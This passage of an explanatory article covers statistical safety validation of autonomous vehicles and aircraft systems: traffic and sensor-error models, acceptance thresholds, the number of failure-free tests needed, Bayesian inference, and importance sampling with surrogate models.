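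*Diffusion models* start with random paths and refine them in many small steps until they resemble real traffic. They are convenient to sample from, and samples are enough to estimate a failure probability by running many simulations and counting failures. Calculating the likelihood of a particular path takes considerably more work, so they are less convenient for ranking failures by likelihood.

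A common way to measure realism is to compare simulated and recorded versions of the same scene. In the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public benchmark launched in 2023, a model receives about one second of a recorded scene and generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds. The benchmark then uses the simulated speeds, distances between road users and positions on the road to estimate how likely the recorded outcome was. In simplified form, if a car travelled at about 10 metres per second in the recording and in 8 of the 32 simulations, the score for its speed would be 8/32, or 0.25.

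A high score is good evidence that a model reproduces ordinary driving, but weak evidence of how well it reproduces crashes. A network might give each car a 1 in 10,000 chance of a dangerous swerve at every half-second step, when the true chance is 1 in 10 million. The swerve would hardly ever appear in 32 eight-second simulations, so the error would barely affect the score. But an hour of driving has 7,200 steps, so the simulated car would swerve about 0.7 times an hour, while a real one would swerve about once in 1,400 hours.

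Errors this large do occur. At one of the Leeds junctions described earlier, the learned traffic model produced collisions more than 15,000 times as often as police recorded them. A tester can reasonably use such a model to simulate realistic surroundings for a vehicle or to suggest failures for engineers to examine. But the likelihood it assigns to a rare manoeuvre needs separate evidence, such as a count of how often that manoeuvre occurs in a much larger set of recordings.

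### Taking the noise from a requirement

Warner and colleagues needed a distribution for the errors in a self-driving truck's estimate of another vehicle's position. Real sensor errors have complicated distributions that are expensive to measure and differ from one set of hardware to another. The team therefore based p(x) on a requirement for how accurate the sensors should be. Errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation that increases with distance:

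σ (along the road) = 0.02 × distance along the road + 1

σ (across the road) = 0.00625 × distance across the road + 0.2

If the distances are in metres, a car 50 metres ahead and 4 metres to the side has a standard deviation of 2 metres along the road and 0.225 metres across it.

Warner and colleagues treat this distribution as an upper bound on sensor error. They argue that a sensor that meets the requirement will produce errors no larger than those in the simulation, so a truck using it should be at least as safe as the simulated one. If they are right, developers can switch between compliant sensors without repeating the tests.

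The argument works if larger errors are always more dangerous and a real sensor's errors differ from the simulated ones only in being smaller. But a limit on the standard deviation alone does not guarantee this, because the timing of errors matters too. Warner and colleagues add up log-probabilities over the time steps, which in effect treats the error at each step as independent of the last. They also found that a collision in their cut-in scenario required errors with a leftward bias. A misaligned camera could produce such a bias because its errors would all point the same way, whereas independent errors tend to cancel out.

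For example, suppose the truck crashes if the sideways error averages more than 0.3 metres to the left over ten steps. If the errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.225 metres, their average has a standard deviation of 0.071 metres, and the chance of a crash is about 1 in 80,000. A second sensor is more accurate at each step, with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, but its error stays the same for all ten steps. The chance of a crash is then about 1 in 15, more than 5,000 times as high.

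A sensor that occasionally makes large errors can also satisfy the limit. If a sensor is off by 5 metres, to the left or right, in one of every 1,000 readings and exact in the rest, its errors have a standard deviation of 0.16 metres. In the normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.225 metres, a 5-metre error would practically never happen, so the simulations would not test the truck's response to one. The noise model also covers only the position of the nearest vehicle, so a sensor could meet the requirement whenever it detected a car and still fail to detect some cars.

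Smaller errors of the same kind are not always safer. If the truck's software ignored any reading that jumped by more than a metre, an error of 0.8 metres could do more harm than one of 2 metres. Engineers can test for this by repeating the simulations with less noise and checking whether failures become rarer.

These problems do not rule out the approach, but the requirement has to be more detailed. It could limit the average error over several seconds, the frequency of large errors and the frequency of missed vehicles. The simulation could then include the worst behaviour those limits allow. Someone would still have to measure each sensor to show that it complied, but engineers would not have to turn those measurements into a full probability distribution or repeat the safety tests.

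### Choosing and combining methods

The four methods differ in what they need and in how easily an outsider can check the result.

| Method | Data needed | Rare conditions | Dependence between variables | Ease of audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounter model | Many recorded flights or encounters | Poor where counts are low | Learned, within the network's arrows | Good: tables of counts |
| Expert model | Published frequencies | Can include events nobody has recorded, at a guessed frequency | Stated as rules, with a chosen amount of noise | Good for the structure, harder for the judgements |
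| Learned traffic model | Very large sets of recorded driving | Poor, because recordings contain few crashes | Learned, including reactions to other road users | Poor: mainly by testing its output |
| Required noise | None for the model, but measurements to prove compliance | Depends on the assumed shape of the distribution | Absent unless the requirement covers it | Very good: a few formulas |

Radar-based encounter models have the best combination of evidence and openness, but few industries have anything like a national radar network. An expert model is a sensible starting point for a new system because engineers can replace the experts' guesses with measured frequencies as records accumulate. For road vehicles, only learned traffic models capture much of the interaction between drivers, so testers may have to accept a model that is hard to inspect and compensate with more checks on its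 output.

A single test may need several of these methods. For a self-driving truck, engineers might take the other vehicles' movements from a learned model, the weather from published statistics and the sensor errors from a requirement. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply the three probabilities, which assumes that traffic, weather and sensor errors are independent. Rain can break that assumption by affecting both the sensors and the other drivers. Suppose a crash happens only when a large sensor error coincides with a close cut-in, and each occurs 1% of the time. If they are independent, they coincide 0.01% of the time. If both occur only in rain, and it rains 10% of the time, each occurs 10% of the time while it is raining. They then coincide 0.1% of the time, ten times as often, even if they are otherwise unrelated. Engineers can avoid this error by sampling the weather first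 and then making both the traffic and the sensor errors depend on it.

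## How low must the failure probability be, and how many tests would show it?

Someone has to set a limit on the failure probability before an assessor can use it to accept or reject a system. The lower the limit, the more tests it takes to show that the system meets it.

### Where acceptance thresholds come from

In aviation, failures with worse consequences must be rarer. The International Federation of Airworthiness gives the figures that the European Union's aviation safety agency applies to vertical take-off aircraft such as air taxis. A minor failure may occur once in 1,000 flight hours. In the agency's "Enhanced" category, a catastrophic failure may occur at most once in a billion flight hours (10^-9 per hour). In the US, the FAA's final rule *System Safety Assessments* (2024) standardised the criteria for assessing the systems of large airplanes.

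The limit has to protect a whole fleet, so it is set over a billion hours, far longer than any one aircraft flies. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate that 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 0.1 probability of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. They also note that the limit for civil transport airplanes excluded software faults. Developers of flight software had to follow prescribed engineering practices instead. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) sum up this approach as requiring a very low failure probability and then, because nobody can prove that a system achieves it, accepting "some other, insufficient method of certification".

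The unit of exposure affects how strict the limit is. According to MathPages' *Probability for Regulatory Requirements*, the aviation figure is the average probability of the failure per flight divided by the average flight length. Suppose a landing system fails catastrophically once in 200 million landings. An aircraft that makes ten-hour flights would then have 0.5 failures per billion hours, which is within the limit, while one that makes one-hour flights would have 5, which exceeds it.

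For collision avoidance, engineers often use a *risk ratio* instead of an absolute limit:

risk ratio = P(near mid-air collision with the system) / P(near mid-air collision without it)

If a million simulated encounters produce 2,000 near mid-air collisions without the system and 200 with it, the ratio is 0.1. An error in the number of encounters per flight hour does not affect this ratio, but for the same reason, the ratio does not measure how dangerous the airspace is.

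For cars, the usual comparison is with human drivers. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock give US rates for 2013 of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. They warn that this benchmark is uncertain, because the rates might be 103 injuries and 382 crashes after allowing for unreported cases. The death rate had also fallen from 1.73 in 1994, so a car that matched the drivers of one year might not match those of a later one.

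RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* compares 500 scenarios and finds that introducing automated cars before they are far safer than people could save hundreds of thousands of lives over time. Part of the benefit comes from the cars improving faster once they are on the road, so the case for a lower safety threshold is weaker if they don't.

Other rules require the absence of "unreasonable risk". Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, summarise the main car standards. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctioning electronics, and engineers using it rate each hazard by its severity, how often people are exposed to it and how easily a driver could control it. ISO 21448 deals with unreasonable risk from a system that works as designed but isn't good enough, such as a camera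 that cannot see through fog. UL 4600 gives assessors a structure for examining the evidence. "Unreasonable" does not specify a failure probability, so a manufacturer or regulator still has to choose one.

Governments have made this choice in different ways. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This is a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles suggest a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 25 miles per hour, that is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, a little over a third of the US rate for 2013. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a car to avoid reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions. US federal regulators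 have long let manufacturers certify their own vehicles, without a numerical limit on failures of the driving software.

### How many failure-free tests are enough?

Suppose an assessor will accept a failure probability of at most p0. If the true probability is exactly p0, then N independent tests drawn from the operational likelihood model will all pass with probability (1 − p0)^N. If the true probability is higher, a clean run is even less likely. The assessor can therefore choose N so that an unacceptable system has at most a 5% chance of passing every test:

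(1 − p0)^N ≤ 0.05, so N ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p0) ≈ 3 / p0

For a failure probability limit of one in a thousand, N is 2,995 tests. For one in 100 million, it is about 300 million. A limit of 10^-9 failures per hour requires about three billion hours of testing, or 342,000 years.

This is what "95% confidence" means in classical statistics. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, stress that it is different from a 95% probability that the system is safe. The confidence level describes how hard the test is for a bad system to pass. Using 95% is a convention. Reaching 99% confidence takes about 4.6 / p0 tests, while 50%, which Kalra and Paddock say the car industry sometimes uses for components, takes about 0.7 / p0.

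A zero-failure test also rejects many good systems. A system with a true failure probability of 0.0005, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing all 2,995 tests. Even a system with a tenth of the allowed failure probability has a 26% chance of failing at least one. If the assessor allows one failure, the number of tests rises to about 4,740, but the second system then has a 92% chance of passing.

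The assessor must choose between these plans before starting. Suppose a tester runs 2,995 tests, sees one failure, and only then decides to continue to 4,740. A system exactly at the limit has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of acceptance from 5% to 7.6%.

The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires all the tests behind a reliability claim to use the same version of the software. If engineers repair a fault after test 2,000, they can't just run the remaining 995, because the repair may have introduced a new fault.

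### The Hoeffding bound

Corso and colleagues give a different formula for the same situation. They use *Hoeffding's inequality*, a general result about averages of random quantities, to state that after N tests without a failure

Pr[P_fail ≥ p0] ≤ 2e^(−2N·p0²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives N = ln 40 / (2·p0²). For a limit of one in a thousand, N is about 1.84 million, which is 616 times as many tests as necessary.

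| Limit p0 | Tests from (1 − p0)^N | Tests from the Hoeffding bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 185 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 18,445 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 1.84 million |
| 0.000001 | 3.0 million | 1.84 trillion |

The Hoeffding bound is so loose because it has to hold for any quantity between 0 and 1, however much it varies. A test result varies most when the system fails half the time, with a variance of 0.25. At a failure probability of 0.001, the variance is only about 0.001. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't depend on the variance, so its test count grows with 1/p0² instead of 1/p0. The factor of 2 in front, which allows for errors in both directions, accounts for little of the difference, since the bound would still require 1.5 million tests without it.

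A tester who follows the formula will not accept a bad system by mistake, but may conclude that a feasible test is impossible. The formula's left-hand side can also mislead. In classical statistics P_fail is a fixed number, so the 5% is the chance of getting such a clean set of tests from an unacceptable system. Assigning a probability to P_fail itself requires a Bayesian calculation.

### Estimating the probability instead of bounding it

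Sometimes the assessor wants to know the failure probability, for instance to compare two designs, and not merely whether it is below a limit. The simplest method is *Monte Carlo estimation*: draw N tests from p(x), count the failures and divide by N. The standard error of this estimate, relative to the true probability p, is

relative error = √((1 − p) / (N·p)) ≈ 1 / √(expected number of failures)

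An error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures. If the system fails once in a million tests, observing that many failures would take about 100 million tests. At one second per simulation, they would take just over three years on one processor or 28 hours on a thousand.

The accuracy of a failure-rate estimate depends on the number of failures observed, so a safer system takes longer to measure. Arief (2025), in *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning*, mentions running simulations for about a month to compare computer-vision models that were 99.99% accurate. Importance sampling, which makes failures more common in testing and then corrects the estimate to account for this, can considerably reduce the number of tests.

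The standard error is only the typical size of the error. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a tester needs (1.96 / 0.2)², or 96, failures to be 95% confident that the estimate is within 20% of the true value. If the failures are deaths, observing that many at the 2013 rate takes 8.8 billion miles.

### Updating a prior belief

Bayesian statistics treats the unknown failure probability as a random quantity. The assessor starts with a *prior* distribution, which describes what they believe before testing, and updates it to a *posterior* distribution using the results. The Beta distribution is convenient here because the update is simple addition. With a prior of Beta(a, b) and k failures in N tests, the posterior is

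Beta(a + k, b + N − k)

and its average is (a + k) / (a + b + N). In effect, the prior counts as a earlier failures and b earlier successes.

The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After 2,995 tests without a failure, the posterior is Beta(1, 2996). Its average is about 0.00033, and it gives a 95% probability that the true value is below 0.001. This is nearly the classical result, but the assessor can now correctly interpret the 95% as the probability that the system meets the limit, given the prior.

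The prior has a strong influence when failures are rare. The *Jeffreys prior*, Beta(0.5, 0.5), another standard choice for an assessor with no particular information, reduces the requirement to about 1,920 tests. An assessor who chose Beta(1, 2000) would need only 995, and one who chose Beta(1, 10000) would be over 99.99% confident before running a single test. In many problems the data soon outweigh the prior, but a few thousand successful tests can't outweigh a prior equivalent to 10,000 of them.

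### Conservative Bayesian inference

Few assessors could defend a complete prior distribution. Zhao and colleagues argue that a statement such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand" is easier to justify, using experience of similar projects or analysis of a backup safety system. Infinitely many priors fit such a statement, and *conservative Bayesian inference* uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim after testing.

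Suppose the developers aimed for a failure probability of ε, which is stricter than the limit p0, and the assessor's confidence that they achieved it is θ. If no test fails, the least favourable prior has just two possible values:

- With probability θ, the failure probability is exactly ε. This is the worst value that still meets the goal.
- With probability 1 − θ, it is just above p0. Of all the unacceptable systems, this one is the most likely to pass every test.

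Bayes' rule then gives the assessor's confidence that the system meets the limit:

confidence = θ(1 − ε)^N / [θ(1 − ε)^N + (1 − θ)(1 − p0)^N]

With a limit of 0.001 and a goal of 0.0001, reaching 95% confidence takes the following numbers of failure-free tests:

| Prior confidence that the goal was met | Failure-free tests needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

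The method requires fewer tests than the classical 2,995 only if the assessor's prior confidence is above about 56%. In the last row, an assessor who is already 95% sure that the system meets the stricter goal needs no tests for the weaker claim, so the entire case depends on how well they can defend that 95%.

Zhao and colleagues apply the method to road deaths. If the assessor is 90% confident beforehand that an automated car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, the car must drive 69 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as they are. If the assessor's prior confidence is 10%, the car must drive 476 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock's classical calculation gives 275 million.

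No amount of failure-free driving can support a claim stricter than the goal ε. The assessor has expressed no view on how far below ε the failure probability might be, so the least favourable prior keeps it at ε. An assessor also cannot reuse the worst-case prior for one question to answer another. Zhao and colleagues warn that the prior that minimises confidence in a limit differs from the one that maximises the expected failure rate, and that confusing the two makes the result too optimistic.

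The method requires much more driving after a failure. In one example, Zhao and colleagues suppose that the cars have caused 43 deaths. An assessor with 90% prior confidence then needs 79 billion miles to support a claim that the cars are 20% better than human drivers, compared with 6.4 billion under a uniform prior. The difference arises because, under the least favourable prior, good cars can now be almost perfect. Such a car would almost never cause a death, so each death is strong evidence that the car is bad.

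Salako and Muhammad find a more extreme case, in which a monitor decides whether a car is in danger and can err by raising a false alarm or by missing a real danger. The assessor believes that the total error rate cannot be zero, but sets no minimum for each kind of error. The monitor then raises one false alarm. Under the least favourable prior, a good monitor's only errors would be missed dangers, so this monitor must be bad. The assessor's confidence drops to zero, and no number of later successes can restore it. Confidence can recover if the assessor can justify a small minimum for each kind of error. It can also recover, after a finite number of tests, if the assessor knows only that the monitor erred once, and not how. Salako and Muhammad conclude that coarse records can make an assessment dangerously optimistic even when the assessor tries to be conservative.

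### The case that testing cannot reach the strictest limits

Two papers from 1993 set out the classic argument. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a flight system with a failure probability of 10^-9 on a ten-hour mission. It would fail once in 10 billion hours on average. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, engineers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure, and a single failure gives only a rough estimate of the failure probability.

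Finding and fixing faults during testing doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the records of a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six faults. On that trend, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Each improvement takes longer than the one before because testing finds the common faults first.

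Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route. If an observer has no prior knowledge and a program has run for a time t0 without failing, the probability that it runs for a further time t is

t0 / (t0 + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000 without one. An observer who wants an even chance of a billion failure-free hours has to watch the program run without failure for a billion hours first, or start with strong prior beliefs. A good record of past projects doesn't easily justify such beliefs. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, the same kind of reasoning gives a probability of (n + 1) / (n + 2) that it will succeed again. After ten successes, that still leaves an 8% chance that the next system will miss its target.

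Kalra and Paddock made the argument familiar outside software engineering by applying it to cars. They assumed a test fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', if no failure occurs | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
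| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than human drivers', if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million | 65 million |

In the last row, the test has an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. After 5 billion miles, the chance would be only 50%. If the cars were 5% safer than human drivers instead of 20%, the test would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before selling the cars.

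These calculations are correct. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level but acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

### Replies to the infeasibility argument

Much of the argument depends on the speed of testing. Butler and Finelli make an exception for a system that receives inputs rarely and can be tested quickly. Testing to their 10^-9 target takes over a million years if the system handles ten inputs a second in real time, but 1.3 years if it handles one input a day and each test lasts a tenth of a second. They thought few real-time control systems would qualify for the exception.

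Collision avoidance comes closer to qualifying, because a simulator can skip the hours in which no other aircraft is near. In the earlier example, an aircraft has one encounter every 500 flight hours. A limit of 10^-9 near-collisions per hour therefore equals 5 × 10^-7 per encounter, and about six million failure-free simulated encounters would show with 95% confidence that the system meets it. At one second each, they would take 69 days on one processor.

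In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini accept that cheap computing has made very large simulated tests feasible, but point out that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test software and the program that judges the results can be trusted. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that a simulator is faithful but thinks that, if it isn't, the real failure rate could be one failure per million hours. That 1% of doubt adds 10^-8 per hour to the expected failure rate, ten times the limit of 10^-9, however many simulations pass.

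A low failure probability can also be easier to show if the system has two separate channels, either of which can prevent an accident. Engineers cannot just multiply the two channels' failure probabilities, because different programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, develop an approach that doesn't require measuring this dependence. The earlier work they extend pairs a complex channel with a second one that may be simple enough to contain no faults. If the first channel fails on one demand in 10,000, and there is one chance in 100 that the second contains any fault, the probability that both fail on a given demand is at most one in a million. Testers can measure the first figure, but the second is a judgement about the design.

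Developers can also measure injuries, which are more common than deaths. Showing that the injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers takes at least 3.9 million miles, which a modest test fleet can drive in months. This doesn't show that the death rate is also no higher, because a car could cause fewer injuries overall but more fatal ones.

The most direct reply is to use a bigger fleet. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, asks why Kalra and Paddock assumed only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 275 million miles in just over five months and 8.8 billion in 14 years. But a fleet of that size would consist of cars in ordinary use, so the evidence would arrive after the decision to deploy. If the cars were ten times as deadly as human drivers, they would kill someone about every five days.

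Staged deployment limits this harm. Salako and Muhammad describe work by Peter Bishop and co-workers in which an operator starts with a small fleet and expands it only as the cars accumulate safe driving. With 1,000 such cars instead of 100,000, the same fault would cause a death about once every 18 months, but it would take far longer to detect. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that regulators could openly set a less strict requirement for a system's early years. They regard this as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, which test results cannot settle.

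## How can a small failure probability be estimated from few tests?

Ordinary sampling runs nearly all its tests in conditions that the system handles well. *Importance sampling* needs far fewer tests because the tester makes failures common, then corrects the estimate for the inflated failure rate.

### How the weighting works

Instead of drawing tests from p(x), the tester draws them from a *proposal distribution*, q(x), under which failures are more common. Multiplying and dividing each term of the failure probability by q(x) leaves the total unchanged:

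P_fail = sum of p(x) × 1{x fails} = sum of q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × 1{x fails}

The last expression is an average over tests drawn from q, in which each failure counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. This ratio is the *weight*, w(x). After N tests, the estimate is

(1/N) × sum of w(x) over the tests that failed

Suppose the delivery drone, which fails in fog whenever the wind is moderate or strong, flies a route where only one flight in 1,000 has fog. The probability of fog with moderate wind is 0.0003 and of fog with strong wind 0.0001, so the failure probability is 0.0004. A tester who simulated 1,000 ordinary flights would probably see no failures.

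The tester now puts fog in half the simulated flights and leaves the wind alone. About 200 of the 1,000 flights fail. Each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 200 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0004. Because the number of failures varies by chance, the estimate has a typical error of about 6%. Ordinary sampling would need about 625,000 flights to get the same error.

### The ideal proposal

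The variance of the estimate depends on q:

variance = (1/N) × [sum of p(x)²/q(x) over all failures − P_fail²]

The sum grows large if q is small where p is not, so a badly chosen q can give a worse estimate than ordinary sampling.

The best q is the failure distribution. For the drone, this means drawing moderate wind with fog 75% of the time and strong wind with fog 25%. Every test then fails, and every weight equals the failure probability, 0.0004, so one test gives the exact answer. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (Renganathan and Booth, 2026) proves that this holds in general.

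Testers cannot use this proposal directly because, to compute q(x), they would need to know which conditions cause failures and divide p(x) by P_fail, the probability they are trying to estimate. Practical methods therefore start with a rough proposal and improve it as test results come in.

### When the proposal misses a failure

A tester who has found only one of the drone's two failures might choose a proposal with moderate wind and fog in 90% of tests and clear air in the rest. About 900 of 1,000 tests fail, each with a weight of 0.0003/0.9, so the estimate is 0.0003. The calculated standard error is only 1% of the estimate. The true failure probability is a third higher, but the tester can't tell this from the results.

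Importance sampling gives the right answer on average only if q gives some probability to every failure that can occur in operation. A common precaution, *defensive* importance sampling, is to draw some of the tests from p itself. If the drone's tester draws the last 10% of tests this way, strong wind with fog can occur, but in only one test in 100,000. There is a 99% chance that 1,000 tests will not include it, and the estimate will again be about 0.0003. In the remaining 1% of cases it will usually appear once, with a weight of 10, and raise the estimate to about 0.0103. These outcomes average 0.0004, so the estimate is unbiased, but a tester who runs the procedure once will almost certainly get an answer that is too low.

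The same thing happened in an experiment by Delecki and colleagues on the pendulum that can fall to either side. Among the methods they tested was the *cross-entropy method*, which draws a batch of runs, fits a simple distribution to the ones nearest to failure, and repeats. It learned to push the pendulum in only one direction. Over ten trials of 50,000 simulations each, its estimates were 54% too low on average, with a spread of only 5 percentage points, so repeating the procedure would have made the wrong answer look more reliable.

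A proposal can also cover the right region but fall off too quickly at the edges. Suppose a disturbance follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the system fails above 3. Values that cause failure have a mean of 3.28 and a standard deviation of 0.27. A normal proposal with that mean and standard deviation gives an estimate with infinite variance, because p(x)²/q(x) grows without limit as x increases. The same happens with any standard deviation below about 0.71. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) addresses this by limiting how narrow each part of a learned proposal can become. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) uses proposals with heavier tails, and includes an example with three failure regions in which a light-tailed proposal misses the third and gives a biased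 estimate.

### Bayesian safety validation

Moss and colleagues designed *Bayesian safety validation* for systems that are slow to run and may output only whether they failed. It uses a *surrogate model*, a fast statistical model that predicts the results of tests nobody has run.

Their surrogate is a *Gaussian process*, which assumes that similar inputs tend to give similar results. For any untested input, it gives a prediction and a standard deviation, which is small near existing tests and grows with distance from them.

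A Gaussian process can predict any real number, but a test result is either 0 (pass) or 1 (failure). Moss and colleagues therefore replace 0 and 1 with values such as 0.01 and 0.99 and convert these to log-odds, ln(y/(1 − y)), which gives about −4.6 and 4.6. They fit the Gaussian process to the log-odds and convert its predictions back into a failure probability, f(x). An input far from every test gets predicted log-odds near zero, so its failure probability is about 0.5. The predicted failure boundary is the line where f(x) equals 0.5.

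In each round t, the algorithm chooses three inputs to test. In the formulas below, σ(x) is the surrogate's standard deviation and c is a constant.

1. To explore, it picks the input with the highest value of σ(x) × p(x)^(1/ct). This is a place where the prediction is uncertain and, in early rounds, where the system will often operate.
2. To refine the boundary, it picks the input with the highest value of [f(x)(1 − f(x)) + 0.1σ(x)] × p(x)^(1/ct). The product f(x)(1 − f(x)) is largest where f(x) is 0.5.
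3. To sample failures, it draws an input at random from the predicted failure region, in proportion to p(x) multiplied by f(x) + 0.1σ(x), a deliberately high estimate of the failure probability.

The exponent in the first two rules makes p matter less as testing goes on. If c is 1 and two inputs are equally uncertain, but one is 100 times as likely in operation, the likelier input scores 100 times as high in round 1, 1.6 times as high in round 10, and only 5% higher in round 100. The search therefore covers common conditions first and unusual ones later. The third rule gives p full weight in every round because it is meant to imitate the ideal proposal.

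The algorithm runs the real system on the three inputs, adds the results to the data and refits the surrogate. After the last round, it lays a grid of 500 by 500 points over the two input variables and calculates

P_fail ≈ (sum of p(x) over grid points where the surrogate predicts failure) / (sum of p(x) over all grid points)

For systems that can pass on one run and fail on another with the same input, Moss and colleagues instead weight the actual test results, add them up, and divide by the sum of the weights.

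The method's estimates for three artificial problems with known answers were off by 0.7%, 0.7% and 0.1% after 999 tests. Fitting the same surrogate to tests chosen in four simpler ways, such as at random or on a regular grid, gave errors of at least 26%, 17% and 0.3%. Choosing tests adaptively therefore made a great difference in the first two problems and little in the third. In a separate experiment on the second problem, leaving out any of the three rules made the estimate less accurate.

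### The runway-detection study

The main case study is the runway detector, a network that marks the runway's corners in each camera image and draws a box around the runway so that other software can work out the aircraft's position during an automatic landing. Each test consisted of a glide slope (the angle of descent) and a distance to the runway. The flight simulator X-Plane produced the view from that point, and the test counted as a failure if the network missed the runway.

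For the operating model, Moss and colleagues gave the glide slope a normal distribution with a mean of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, and allowed tests from 1 to 7 degrees. They gave the distance a half-normal distribution that peaks at the runway, with a standard deviation of 1 nautical mile and a cut-off at 4 nautical miles. Under this model, about 95% of images have a glide slope between 2 and 4 degrees, and about 95% come from within 2 nautical miles of the runway.

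The algorithm ran for 333 rounds, or 999 tests. The network missed the runway in 571 of them, and the failures fell into several separate regions. The estimated failure probability stabilized after just over 400 tests and ended at 0.0058. Ordinary sampling would have produced about 6 failures in 999 tests, giving an estimate with a typical error of around 40%.

The failure probability of 0.0058 is per sampled image, not per landing. The share of landings affected depends on how much the misses cluster within the same landings. Some clustering is likely, because an aircraft that descends through one of the failure regions will probably stay in it for many consecutive images.

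The operating model takes 68% of its images from the last nautical mile, because the aircraft most needs to detect the runway there. A camera taking pictures at regular intervals during a constant-speed approach from 4 nautical miles out would take only about a quarter of its pictures there, so the figure isn't an average over the images of a typical landing either. Estimating a failure probability per landing would require tests that simulate whole approaches.

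### Errors in the surrogate

The final sum over the grid accurately estimates the surrogate's failure probability, but the surrogate may be wrong about the runway detector. Suppose the detector failed at every glide slope above 4.25 degrees, and such slopes had a probability of 0.0062 under the operating model. A surrogate that placed the failure boundary at 4.3 degrees would give 0.0047, about a quarter too low. Using more grid points would not correct this error. Booth and Renganathan (2024), in *Two-stage Design for Failure Probability Estimation with Gaussian Process Surrogates*, warn that such an estimate "inherits the bias of the surrogate".

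To address this, they stop refining the boundary once further tests hardly change the estimate. The tester then draws many inputs from p, uses the surrogate to classify most of them, and runs the real system on those whose classification is least certain. They preferred this to importance sampling, which they found too variable with only a few hundred tests.

Two years later, in 2026, Renganathan and Booth proposed a different importance sampling method. It uses the surrogate only to help choose the tests and applies the weights to the real system's results, so a poor surrogate makes the estimate noisier instead of biasing it. They also mix p into the proposal, so that with enough tests the search reaches every part of the input space. They prove that the estimate converges to the true failure probability as the number of tests grows without limit. But the drone example shows that 1,000 tests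 with the same kind of protection can easily miss a quarter of the failure probability.

Checking directly for failures that the surrogate missed takes many tests. A tester could draw ordinary tests from the region where the surrogate predicts success. If 1,000 of them all passed, the missed failures could still have a total probability of up to 0.003, at 95% confidence, which is half the runway estimate. Lowering this upper limit to a tenth of the estimate would take about 5,200 passing tests, far more than the 999 in the study.

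The runway study also has only two input variables, so p leaves out everything else about the scene. Moss and colleagues suggest adding roll angle, time of day, weather and different airports. If 999 tests are spread evenly, they cover about 32 values of each variable when there are two variables, but only about three when there are six. The final step would also need another method, because a grid with 500 points along each of six axes would have about 16 million billion points. The time needed to fit a standard Gaussian process also grows with the cube of the number of tests.

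*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) handles much larger inputs, including driving scenarios described by 384 numbers. It replaces the Gaussian process with a neural network and adds results from a less demanding test, such as replaying a recorded drive that the car's decisions can't change. The method found up to twice as many failures as the alternatives from the same number of full tests. Because it selects tests partly for variety and does not weight them, it produces a collection of failures but does not estimate the failure probability.

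### Proposals that depend on the state

Simulations that unfold over time have many more variables. An aircraft simulation with 200 time steps and six sensor errors at each step has 1,200. A run's weight is the product of its steps' weights, so small variations compound. If the steps are independent and each step's weight has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.05, the weight of a 200-step run has a variance of about 17,000.

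Delecki and colleagues reduce the problem by learning a proposal for one step at a time. A small neural network takes the current state and outputs the mean and spread of a normal distribution, and the algorithm draws the next disturbance from that distribution. For the pendulum, the network learned to push whichever way the pendulum was leaning, so it produced falls on both sides.

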